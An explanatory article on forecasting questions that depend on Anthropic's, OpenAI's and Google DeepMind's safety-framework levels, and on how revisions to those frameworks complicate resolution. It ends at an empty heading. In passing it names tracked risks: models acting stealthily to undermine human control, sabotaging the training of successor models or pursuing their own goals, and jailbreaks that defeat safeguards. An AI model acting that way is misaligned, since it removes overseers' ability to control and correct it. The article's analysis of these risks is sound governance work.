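# Forecasting Questions Tied to AI Developers' Safety Frameworks, and What Happens When the Frameworks Change

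## What do these forecasting questions ask, and who decides the answer?

People answer a forecasting question by giving the probability of a future event. Each question has resolution criteria, which define what counts as YES or NO and which source settles the matter. A resolver (a person, a panel or a platform) later applies these criteria. When the event is an AI model gaining a dangerous ability, the source is often the company that built the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy under which they test their own models for such abilities, and many questions are about whether one of these companies will announce that a model has reached a given level.

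One question was whether, by the end of 2025, any AI system would "be reported by OpenAI" as having "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on Persuasion". It comes from a survey that AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains the terms. OpenAI at that time rated its models in four risk categories, each on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. Persuasion covered the risk that a model's output, whether a fixed text or a live exchange, would convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. A pre-mitigation score is the model's rating before OpenAI adds protections. The reference point was OpenAI's o1-preview, which was rated Medium, so YES required a rating at least one step higher.

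Forecasters thought this quite possible. The median respondent gave it a 40% chance, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The same question ran on the forecasting site Metaculus, where its main page (2024) at one point showed 52% from only 11 forecasters. A second Metaculus page (2025), which belonged to Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, closed in February 2025 at 41% with only ten forecasters.

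A more persuasive model would not have been enough to get there. OpenAI also had to go on testing for persuasion, because without a test there is no score. It had to keep persuasion as a category in its policy. It had to keep a level with the name High, and with something like the meaning that High had in 2024. Then it had to publish the result before the year was out. Each of these was a decision for OpenAI alone, and somebody who knew everything about the persuasive powers of the next model could still have lost on any of them. (OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, and the survey closed the question without an answer.)

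Some question writers have partly anticipated framework changes. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system*, a play-money prediction market, depends on Anthropic disclosing that a model qualifies for a certain level. Under the market's rules, if Anthropic announces a policy that would keep such a finding secret, the market closes as N/A one year later. The persuasion question had no such rule. Under a literal reading, a year without a report from OpenAI means the question resolves NO. But one can also argue that a question about a score has no answer once nobody assigns that score, so it should be annulled, meaning closed without an answer. The outcome depends on who resolves the question and what rules they must follow.

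### Safety frameworks and their labels

These questions are based on safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that AI developers publish on which capabilities call for which safeguards. In its framework, a developer sets capability thresholds, each describing an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer then tests new models for signs of each ability. If a model has one, the framework requires a stronger safeguard standard, which is a set of measures such as tighter security against theft of the model, filters on its answers and limits on who may use it. The developer also interprets the test results and can revise the whole policy.

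Anthropic's labels are AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, based Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* on Anthropic's original definition. Under it, ASL-3 systems are those that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared to non-AI baselines", such as search engines or textbooks, or that show a low level of autonomy. Anthropic later used the ASL numbers mainly for safeguard standards and named the dangerous abilities separately. One of these is CBRN-3, the threshold at which a model can give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It appears in the background to Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*.

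OpenAI's Preparedness levels take their name from its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2023 edition, which Epoch AI quotes, a model reached the High level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave people with basic training enough additional help to create a CBRN threat. The framework's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate course in biology.

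Google DeepMind's term, critical capability level (CCL), is the easiest of these labels to understand because it means a capability threshold. The company's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a biology CCL for a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats.

These thresholds all reflect the fear that a person without much expertise could make a weapon with a model's help, but they have different criteria. A model could also reach OpenAI's High by helping experts create novel threats, which the DeepMind level didn't cover. The original ASL-3 could apply to a model with no knowledge of biology if it was autonomous enough. So a forecast about one company's label doesn't carry over to another's, even where the danger sounds the same.

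### Capability, statement, safeguard

Saying that a model "is ASL-3" can mean that it has the capability the threshold describes, that Anthropic has said so, or that Anthropic runs it behind the ASL-3 safeguards. In the simple case, all three are true because the model has the capability, the tests find it, and Anthropic says so and puts the safeguards in place. Most of the trouble with these questions comes from cases where only some of the three are true.

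If a developer's tests fail to bring out an ability that a model has, the developer won't report the capability and may not have a safeguard for it. A developer can also add safeguards before it knows whether a model has a capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 measures in May 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out. Such a precautionary designation puts a safeguard in place without a statement that the capability exists.

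Traders on Manifold disagreed over this. One argued that Mowshowitz's market was about whether a model had "ASL-3 level capabilities", and that a model merely "subject to ASL-3 level safety measures" did not qualify. Another replied that if Anthropic has to deploy the precautions, then the model is ASL-3, because that is how danger works in practice. Both views are sensible, but they answer different questions, and the market's title fits either.

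Other questions are more explicit about what they track. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* depends only on a statement, which Anthropic or its leadership must make clearly, credibly and "without hedging". A precautionary designation would fail almost by definition, because it is a hedge. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) also depends on a report, here of CBRN risk level 4; the combined forecast of three people was October 2027. The title of the Manifold market on when Anthropic will "reach or surpass" ASL-4 suggests a question about capability, but its description begins "As reported by Anthropic".

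The persuasion question is worded fairly carefully. "Pre-mitigation" means the score is for the model without its safeguards. "Reported by OpenAI" means the answer depends on what OpenAI stated, so a very persuasive model that OpenAI never rated would not have counted, even if outside researchers had found it persuasive.

### Who resolves the question

**Metaculus** collects probabilities from its users and combines them into a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Users don't bet. According to the Metaculus FAQ, only administrators can resolve questions. The FAQ compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters agreed to be scored by that text, so administrators follow it wherever they reasonably can. A question's background section doesn't count, except in rare or older cases where the criteria can't be understood without it. Under Metaculus' *Question writing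 and submission guidelines*, question authors should move long details into the fine print, which is part of the criteria, and may not give themselves the power to resolve. For a few unusually important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority over that one question.

Metaculus can close a question without an answer in two ways, and it scores neither. It marks a question "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear enough but an assumption behind the question has failed. According to its FAQ, question writers often leave such assumptions unstated, including that a data source will keep its methodology and that an organisation will provide information about an event. A question about a developer's safety level depends on both of these assumptions.

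If the administrators judge a question's source defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they make a best effort to find a functional equivalent before giving up on the question, unless the criteria rule that out. This works well for something like a temperature record, because several bodies measure global temperature. An equivalent of OpenAI's persuasion score is much harder to identify, because another company's rating concerns a different model and an academic study of persuasion has no level called High.

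In its checklist for approving questions, Metaculus treats a named source as a stand-in for the "true answer" unless the question writer stresses that the source itself is the point. Someone who writes "according to OpenAI" should therefore specify whether the question is about what is true or about how OpenAI will behave.

The Metaculus guidelines call changes to a question after it opens "highly discouraged", and the site typically notes any changes in the question's text and in the comments. Under the FAQ, changes must be fair to people who have already forecast. Administrators may clarify a question that has not been open long or whose criteria contradict each other, or add detail where there was none, provided that the meaning stays substantially the same. When no clarification would be fair, they often annul the question. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting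 Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the site's historical annulment rate at about 8% across all subjects. In a sample of 100 questions written by their own software, a human checker found three that needed annulling, and in all three the data source had failed to supply the data.

Metaculus also hosts "Communities", spaces that outside forecasters run themselves. Their curators can publish questions within minutes and, according to Metaculus' *Experimenting with Minitaculuses*, "can resolve them at will". The persuasion question is in one of these communities, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, whose moderator has the username "romeodean", presumably the Romeo Dean who helped write up the survey. The question on CBRN level 4 also comes from a community. Readers who see the Metaculus name may therefore be wrong to assume that neutral staff will resolve these questions.

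**Manifold** is a prediction market that runs on mana, a currency with no cash value. Traders buy YES or NO shares, and the price serves as the probability. The person who created the market resolves it and, in the words of Manifold's FAQ, "is free to use their judgment". In the text of his ASL-3 market, Mowshowitz promised to give large weight to Anthropic's statements and general consensus, but to decide otherwise if he felt strongly enough. He also reserved the right to modify the details of resolution "for clarity and intent", and said he would adopt Anthropic's definition of autonomy if the company clarified it. Traders in such a market are therefore betting on his judgment as well as on the model. One of his general rules for all his markets, as a commenter quotes it under *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, lets him resolve a market early when the price is above 95% or below 5%,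 he agrees with it, and too little uncertainty remains to keep the market interesting.

Manifold's guidance for moderators lets them correct a creator's resolution when everyone agrees that it is wrong under the market's criteria. If the creator's choice is defensible, "even if poorly", moderators may comment but must not change it. If the creator has gone missing and the criteria are unclear, three out of three moderators must agree on an interpretation; otherwise, the market resolves to N/A.

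Manifold's form of annulment is N/A, which the FAQ limits to moderators and staff and warns creators not to count on. An N/A resolution returns every trader's stake and takes back the profits of anyone who had already sold at a gain, which can push an account below zero. In an awkward case, a creator can resolve to a percentage between YES and NO, but the FAQ generally recommends a full YES or NO. So when a framework changes while a question is open, Manifold creators have more reason to pick YES or NO, whereas a Metaculus administrator can annul the question. I expect the two sites to resolve such questions differently, even when the people in charge read the evidence identically.

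In a survey, the organisers decide the answers, and they have no platform's rules to follow unless they write their own. Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, entered her predictions in one survey on December 13, 2024, then waited for Sage, the team behind it, to post the answers. Respondents couldn't sell their positions as they could in a market, or appeal to a moderator. The organisers can also adapt a question to events. One question in the same survey concerned the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. After xAI bought the social network X, whose income has little to do with AI models, Binksmith and colleagues announced that they would use their own estimate of xAI's AI-related revenue. The change is sensible, but it substitutes the organisers' estimate for the publicly reported figures the question had asked for.

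There seem to be no real-money markets on AI safety levels so far. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*, describes betting on AI outcomes such as model releases on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known exchanges. A search of Polymarket for ASL-4 found no markets on safety levels, and it is unclear whether Kalshi has listed one. If Polymarket did list one, the market's written rules would override its title, and the exchange could add to those rules after trading began. Polymarket's *How are markets clarified* provides for an "Additional context" update in rare, unforeseen cases. Insider trading would also be a concern, because the staff who assign a safety level know it before anyone else does. Drew reports that companies are already trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

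### Why question writers use the developers' labels

Building a question on a company's label has drawbacks, but the alternative is to describe the danger in ordinary words, such as "can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon". Even much less vague wording can be surprisingly hard to interpret. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal products for under $100. The two sides needed an arbiter because it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant.

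A label avoids that argument, or at least leaves it to somebody else. The developer publishes the label on a known date, usually when it releases a model, and a resolver can look it up in minutes. That speed matters because, under its guidelines, Metaculus rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle. The guidelines also recommend authoritative sources and a thought experiment, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which a clairvoyant must be able to say definitively whether the criteria came true. "Did OpenAI report High?" passes this test, but "Is the model dangerously persuasive?" does not.

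The stronger reason is that nobody can test these dangers in public. Showing publicly that a model helps novices make a pathogen would require letting novices try, or publishing enough of the model's help for others to judge it. Metaculus would refuse a question that encouraged either, because its content rules exclude questions that create incentives for harmful acts or spread hazardous information, and the rules give building a bioweapon as an example of hazardous information. The developer can test a version of the model without the usual protections in private and release only a level. For a forecaster who cares about biological risk, that level may be the best public signal available, even though the company is evaluating its own model.

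Metaculus's checklist for moderators warns against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, such as when the losing candidate in an election will concede. Public figures under pressure tend to use vague or softened language, and forecasters then disagree about whether it counts. The checklist makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, and "High" and "ASL-3" seem to qualify. But even when the term is well defined, a developer that would rather not announce a dangerous capability can delay the finding or phrase it so that the term never appears.

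Some respondents to the AI Digest survey lowered their forecasts for OpenAI's risk levels because they expected the company to under-report. Epoch AI later concluded that they had probably overrated the incentive to under-report, and that for CBRN their bigger mistake was underestimating how much help the models could give. That is mildly reassuring, but it is based on one company's ratings over a single year.

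## How have developers rewritten the levels that the questions name?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all changed what their levels mean. They have removed some levels and made others easier or harder to reach without renaming them. Anthropic has revised its framework most often, and its revisions are the easiest to follow because the company keeps old editions online and explains most changes in a changelog.

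### Anthropic: nine editions in under three years

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In mid-November 2026, the latest version listed on its website was 3.4.

| Edition | In force from | Change to the levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Defines ASL-1 to ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Makes "ASL" a name for safeguards and adds separate capability thresholds |
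| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a second CBRN threshold and splits the one for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Drops the higher ASLs and redraws the thresholds |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Rewords the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | None (changes to oversight only) |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
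| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Rewords the threshold for automated research again |

The first edition of Anthropic's framework lasted almost 13 months, but the five most recent all took effect within five months. Under the current rules, Anthropic's board approves each change, and forecasters may get no warning because the company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

Anthropic documents its small revisions best. It provides a marked-up comparison with the previous text for versions 2.2 and 3.1 through 3.4, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which changed the levels most. In the changelog, Anthropic describes 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate post.

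### From dangerous models to safeguards

In the first edition, Anthropic (2023) assigned ASL-1 to systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program trained only to play chess. It assigned ASL-2 to models, including its own Claude 2, with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too weak to matter much.

A model counted as an "ASL-3 model" if it met either the misuse condition or the autonomy condition. The autonomy condition required early signs that the model could replicate itself without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate across a list of test tasks. A model also qualified if it could reach that rate with further training and better tools costing less than 1% of its total training budget.

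Anthropic wrote in a footnote that an ASL number referred primarily to a set of safety measures, and that calling a model "ASL-3" was a colloquial way of saying that its abilities merited those measures. Under another footnote, a model's level could fall without any change in the model. For example, a model that had needed ASL-3 measures might need only ASL-2 measures if defences against biological attacks improved enough. So from the start, "is ASL-3" could be read as a description of the model or as a statement about the safety measures it needed, and only the footnotes explained the second meaning.

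The second edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), adopted the footnote's meaning. It defined ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures and used separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed them.

The new edition also changed which models needed ASL-3 safeguards. The replication test became a "checkpoint", which led to more evaluation and preparation but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it had chosen the earlier test partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication at that level didn't call for ASL-3. A model that could replicate itself but was useless for making weapons would have been an ASL-3 model in 2023, but might not have needed ASL-3 safeguards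 a year later.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), a model could need only one of the two ASL-3 standards, which covered deployment (against misuse) and security (against theft). A model that reached CBRN-3 needed both, but one that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic (AI R&D-4) needed only the security standard, plus a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. If a question asked whether a model was "under ASL-3", the resolver would have to decide whether one standard was enough.

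Six weeks later, Anthropic changed the security standard itself. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also excludes sophisticated insiders generally, and all insiders whom a state has compromised. Anthropic argued that the CBRN-3 danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. That may well be right, but the change made a question on whether Anthropic would meet its ASL-3 security standard easier to resolve YES, even if the company's security had not changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 later the same month.

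### What is left of the levels in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) abandoned the system of levels with specified safeguards for each. Its Appendix B, "Notes on ASLs", also appears in version 3.4, where Anthropic says it still uses the term "ASL" for the safeguards it maintains on existing models. For future abilities, the company now considers a list of specific controls "overly rigid". It prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems, and which attackers that argument should cover.

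Anthropic's rewritten policy still uses the term ASL-3 for protections the company already has in place. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs and controls on who can bypass the filters. ASL-4 does not correspond to any existing safeguards, and Anthropic removed the references to ASL-4 standards when it rewrote the policy.

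Williams and Freund compare the new thresholds with the old ones in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic divided chemical and biological risks into "novel" and "non-novel" weapons and added a category for high-stakes sabotage, such as a model interfering with the training of its successors. It removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the new policy, but suggest that Anthropic may have come to see such risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

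Even CBRN-3, the threshold that changed least, has different wording. In 2025 it covered helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use CBRN weapons. The July 2026 wording for non-novel weapons covers the same people and much the same kind of help, but only for chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic has also changed its examples of "catastrophic" harm. In 2023 they were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.4, they are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it means the word in its plain sense, so the new examples may not be a strict new test, but a forecaster who relied on the 2023 examples would probably expect the threshold to be met sooner than one who relied on the new ones.

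### The threshold for automated research

The threshold Anthropic has changed most is the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic added it in version 2.0 of its framework and split it into two levels in version 2.1. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was AI that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The higher level, AI R&D-5, was "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which means much faster combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it.

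Version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single threshold, which a model meets if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic had earlier used this test for AI R&D-5, as Williams and Freund point out, so version 3.0 in effect removed the lower level.

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". A question about when Anthropic would report AI R&D-4 thus lost its threshold just when YES was starting to look likely. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid reporting that a model had crossed the threshold, because it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which was a large part of what crossing the threshold would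 have required.

Anthropic revised the new threshold twice more within five months. Readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic meant capabilities, and a footnote in the current text illustrates how much progress this requires. If a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, the effective increase is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a year at double the rate must bring an 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity will not necessarily achieve that, because doubling one input to progress doesn't have to double the progress.

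In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI doubling the rate of AI progress doesn't count if it only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and that the tools kept it at the old pace. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, yet nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend could continue.

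Anthropic's current threshold can be met in either of two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as it would otherwise predict and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. In the second case, automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

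The words "or expect" mattered when Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document released with the model), Anthropic had said that it did not believe this model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

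Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. I think he is right, but they would lead a resolver to opposite answers. "Will Anthropic report that it has met its automated R&D threshold?" resolves YES, while "Will Anthropic report that one of its models has met the threshold?" looks like NO, at least for now. Before November, few question writers would have thought the difference worth spelling out.

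Outside evidence doesn't settle the matter either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but considers it "plausible" that the models had crossed their early warning threshold. Reviewers with that much access could only say "plausible", so a resolver working from public documents will usually have to accept the developer's answer.

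### OpenAI: fewer categories and fewer levels

OpenAI has revised its framework less often, but its April 2025 rewrite changed both the categories and the scale. The four categories of the 2023 Preparedness Framework were cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI scored each model before adding protections (pre-mitigation) and again afterward (post-mitigation). It could release a model only if every post-mitigation score was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every post-mitigation score was High or lower.

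The April 2025 edition tracks three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has only two levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI also stopped giving each model a pair of scores. It now determines whether a model has reached a level, then separately whether the safeguards are good enough.

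OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through its rules on how models behave and how people may use them. It moved nuclear and radiological threats into a "research category", a group of risks that it studies but has not set levels for. It also split up the autonomy category, making self-improvement a tracked category and moving long-range autonomy and self-replication into the research group.

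A 2024 question on whether OpenAI would rate a model Medium for autonomy before mitigations would therefore have lost its category, level and type of score on the same day. OpenAI also changed the definition of High for biology, but a question about that rating seems much safer because the level's name and most of the subject stayed the same. In August 2026, the press reported that OpenAI was planning another rewrite, so the current labels may not last either.

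### Google DeepMind: merged and added levels

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had seven CCLs in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The biosecurity levels included one for non-experts and another for helping experts develop novel threats.

In the second edition, from February 2025, a single CBRN level replaced both. It applied to a model that could significantly help an actor with few resources and so substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. DeepMind also dropped the general autonomy level and added levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model could understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. For a question about the old level for non-experts, the new CBRN level is the obvious successor, but it covers more kinds of weapon and describes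 the person receiving help differently. A question about the expert level is harder to carry over, because an expert developing a novel threat may have plenty of resources.

DeepMind's third edition, from September 2025, added a CCL for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. This level is close to the persuasion level that OpenAI had removed five months earlier. Between these two changes, Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but did not understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. The three companies made different decisions about similar models in the same year, so whether a risk has a level at all depends heavily on which company the question names.

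### What each kind of change does to a question

The revisions fall into a few types, and each creates a different problem for a question that is still open.

| Type of change | Documented example | Effect on an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Category removed | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion (April 2025) | The developer no longer produces the rating |
| Level abolished | OpenAI drops Low and Medium (April 2025) | The category may survive, but the named level doesn't |
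| Category split or renamed | Anthropic divides its AI research threshold into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 (March 2025) | Someone must choose which successor counts |
| Same name, new threshold | Anthropic rewords "Automated R&D" (July 2026) | The question still works, but asks about a different event |
| Label moved from model to safeguards | Anthropic redefines "ASL" (October 2024) | Safeguards can go up without a finding about the model |
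| Label moved from model to company | Anthropic says it has met the automated R&D threshold, as Zinner reports (November 2026) | The company can qualify when no single model does |

A single revision can belong to several types. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed some risks, split another and abolished levels.

Redefining a threshold under the same name can do more harm than removing a category. When a category disappears, forecasters notice, complain and ask for a ruling. When only the definition changes, a resolver can find the threshold's name in the latest document and resolve the question without realising that the forecasters were predicting something else. The July 2026 change to automated R&D would be easy to miss in this way, because the heading stayed the same and the new conditions are in the detailed text.

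### Are the revisions improvements or retreats?

Developers can fairly say that they never promised to keep the levels fixed. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that trying to define all future levels at once would "almost certainly not stand the test of time", and compared its system to building an aeroplane while flying it. Anyone who wrote a question on ASL-3 had therefore been told that the definition could change. The company still calls the policy a "living document".

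Some revisions also reflect what the developers learned. The replication test is one example, and the interval between evaluations is another. After the first year, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and, in others, had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work. This loosened the rule, but outsiders may well learn more from careful tests every six months than from hurried ones every three.

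The third reason is competition, and it is much more controversial. In version 3.4, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's April 2025 edition similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has said since February 2025 that its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

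Critics answer that a commitment is weaker if it depends on competitors. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models got ahead of its safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that general promise with a commitment to delay only in some situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. At the highest research threshold, the old policy also required protection against theft by the most capable states, which version 3.0 moved into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers fall behind careless ones, "has not yet arisen".

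Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But even the first edition's promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, and the second edition let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. In the rewrite, Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would probably break.

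I think the critics are right that Anthropic weakened its commitments about future models, and Anthropic is right that it did not lower its current protections. For forecasting questions, though, the most interesting part of the dispute is incentives. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic justified the rewrite partly by arguing that the old thresholds discouraged honesty. If crossing a threshold meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Under version 3.0 a declaration has milder consequences, so Anthropic should be more willing to make it.

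The November 2026 announcement fits this prediction. Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that it had met its most serious research threshold, before any released model had clearly met it. This is only one case, and Anthropic's research had sped up since the rewrite, so the company might have said the same under the old rules. But if the argument is correct, weaker commitments could make a developer's labels more informative about its models, and forecasters would be wrong to treat every loosened framework as a reason to expect fewer announcements.

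## What happened when OpenAI dropped one risk category and redefined another?

When OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the 2025 AI Digest survey had four questions based on the old framework, one for each risk category. OpenAI's scores had already settled the questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy. The questions on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats were still open, and OpenAI no longer published the scores needed to resolve them. In May the survey's organisers said they would leave both unresolved, but in the final results they left only the persuasion question unresolved and resolved the CBRN question as YES.

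### The four questions

Binksmith and colleagues closed the survey in January 2025 with 421 respondents after filtering the data. Respondents could skip questions. According to Epoch AI, most came from AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Three-quarters also thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would have extremely bad results, so the group was inclined to take dangerous capabilities seriously.

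The wording of the four questions differed only in the category and the level. Each was whether OpenAI would report, "as of December 31st 2025", an AI system "having a pre-mitigation score of" the given level or higher.

| Category | Level needed for YES | Median probability of YES | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | YES |
| CBRN | High | 30% | YES |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | N/A |
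| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | YES |

The organisers counted any score reported before the deadline, which let the cybersecurity and autonomy questions resolve early. This is the more natural reading of "as of", though a stricter one could require a score to still be in effect on the last day of the year, when OpenAI no longer gave scores of this kind.

### Where o1-preview stood

The organisers wanted to know whether OpenAI's scores would rise above those of o1-preview, its most advanced model when they wrote the survey. Published accounts disagree about that baseline. In their May 2025 update, Binksmith and colleagues put o1-preview at Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI reports the reverse. Both put it at Medium on persuasion and Low on model autonomy.

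OpenAI released its system card for the first o1 models on September 12, 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reproduces OpenAI's scorecard, which rates the models Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reports the same four scores. OpenAI's card for the full o1 model, published that December, gave the chemical and biological score as "Medium (same as o1-preview)".

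The survey questions also suggest that o1-preview had not reached Medium on cybersecurity, since otherwise there would have been no reason to ask whether a model would.

Binksmith and colleagues seem to have swapped CBRN and cybersecurity by accident. The update came out after the survey had closed, and respondents had seen some figures from OpenAI's own evaluations, so the error may not have affected any forecasts. But anyone who reads only the update will think that CBRN had to rise by two levels. Respondents gave a 30% chance to a rise of one level, and the same forecast for a rise of two would have been bold.

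OpenAI had also recently raised its CBRN score. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, GPT-4o had been at Low, and OpenAI moved to Medium because o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. The tests did not establish whether the model could help a novice. Under the 2023 framework, substantial help to people with basic training was one of the two ways to reach High, so forecasters had little evidence about how close OpenAI was to that level.

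### Two questions that resolved in time

In its *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for model autonomy before mitigations, so the question about that category resolved YES. It was still Low on cybersecurity. Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks on the web, then reached Medium on cybersecurity, and the organisers resolved that question YES too.

Both results came shortly before the April framework removed the Medium level. If OpenAI had released Deep Research a few months later, it would have reported only whether the model reached High. A finding of "below High" covers everything from the old Low to the top of the old Medium, so the cybersecurity question would have had no clear answer either, even though the model's abilities would have been the same.

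CBRN came close to resolving under the old framework as well. In the Deep Research card, which Binksmith and colleagues quote, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It added that this would cross its High threshold, which it expected models to reach in the near future. The survey had already closed, so respondents couldn't raise their forecasts.

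OpenAI changed frameworks before it reported any such model. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new framework, reported that neither model reached High in any of the three categories OpenAI now tracked.

### The reversal on CBRN

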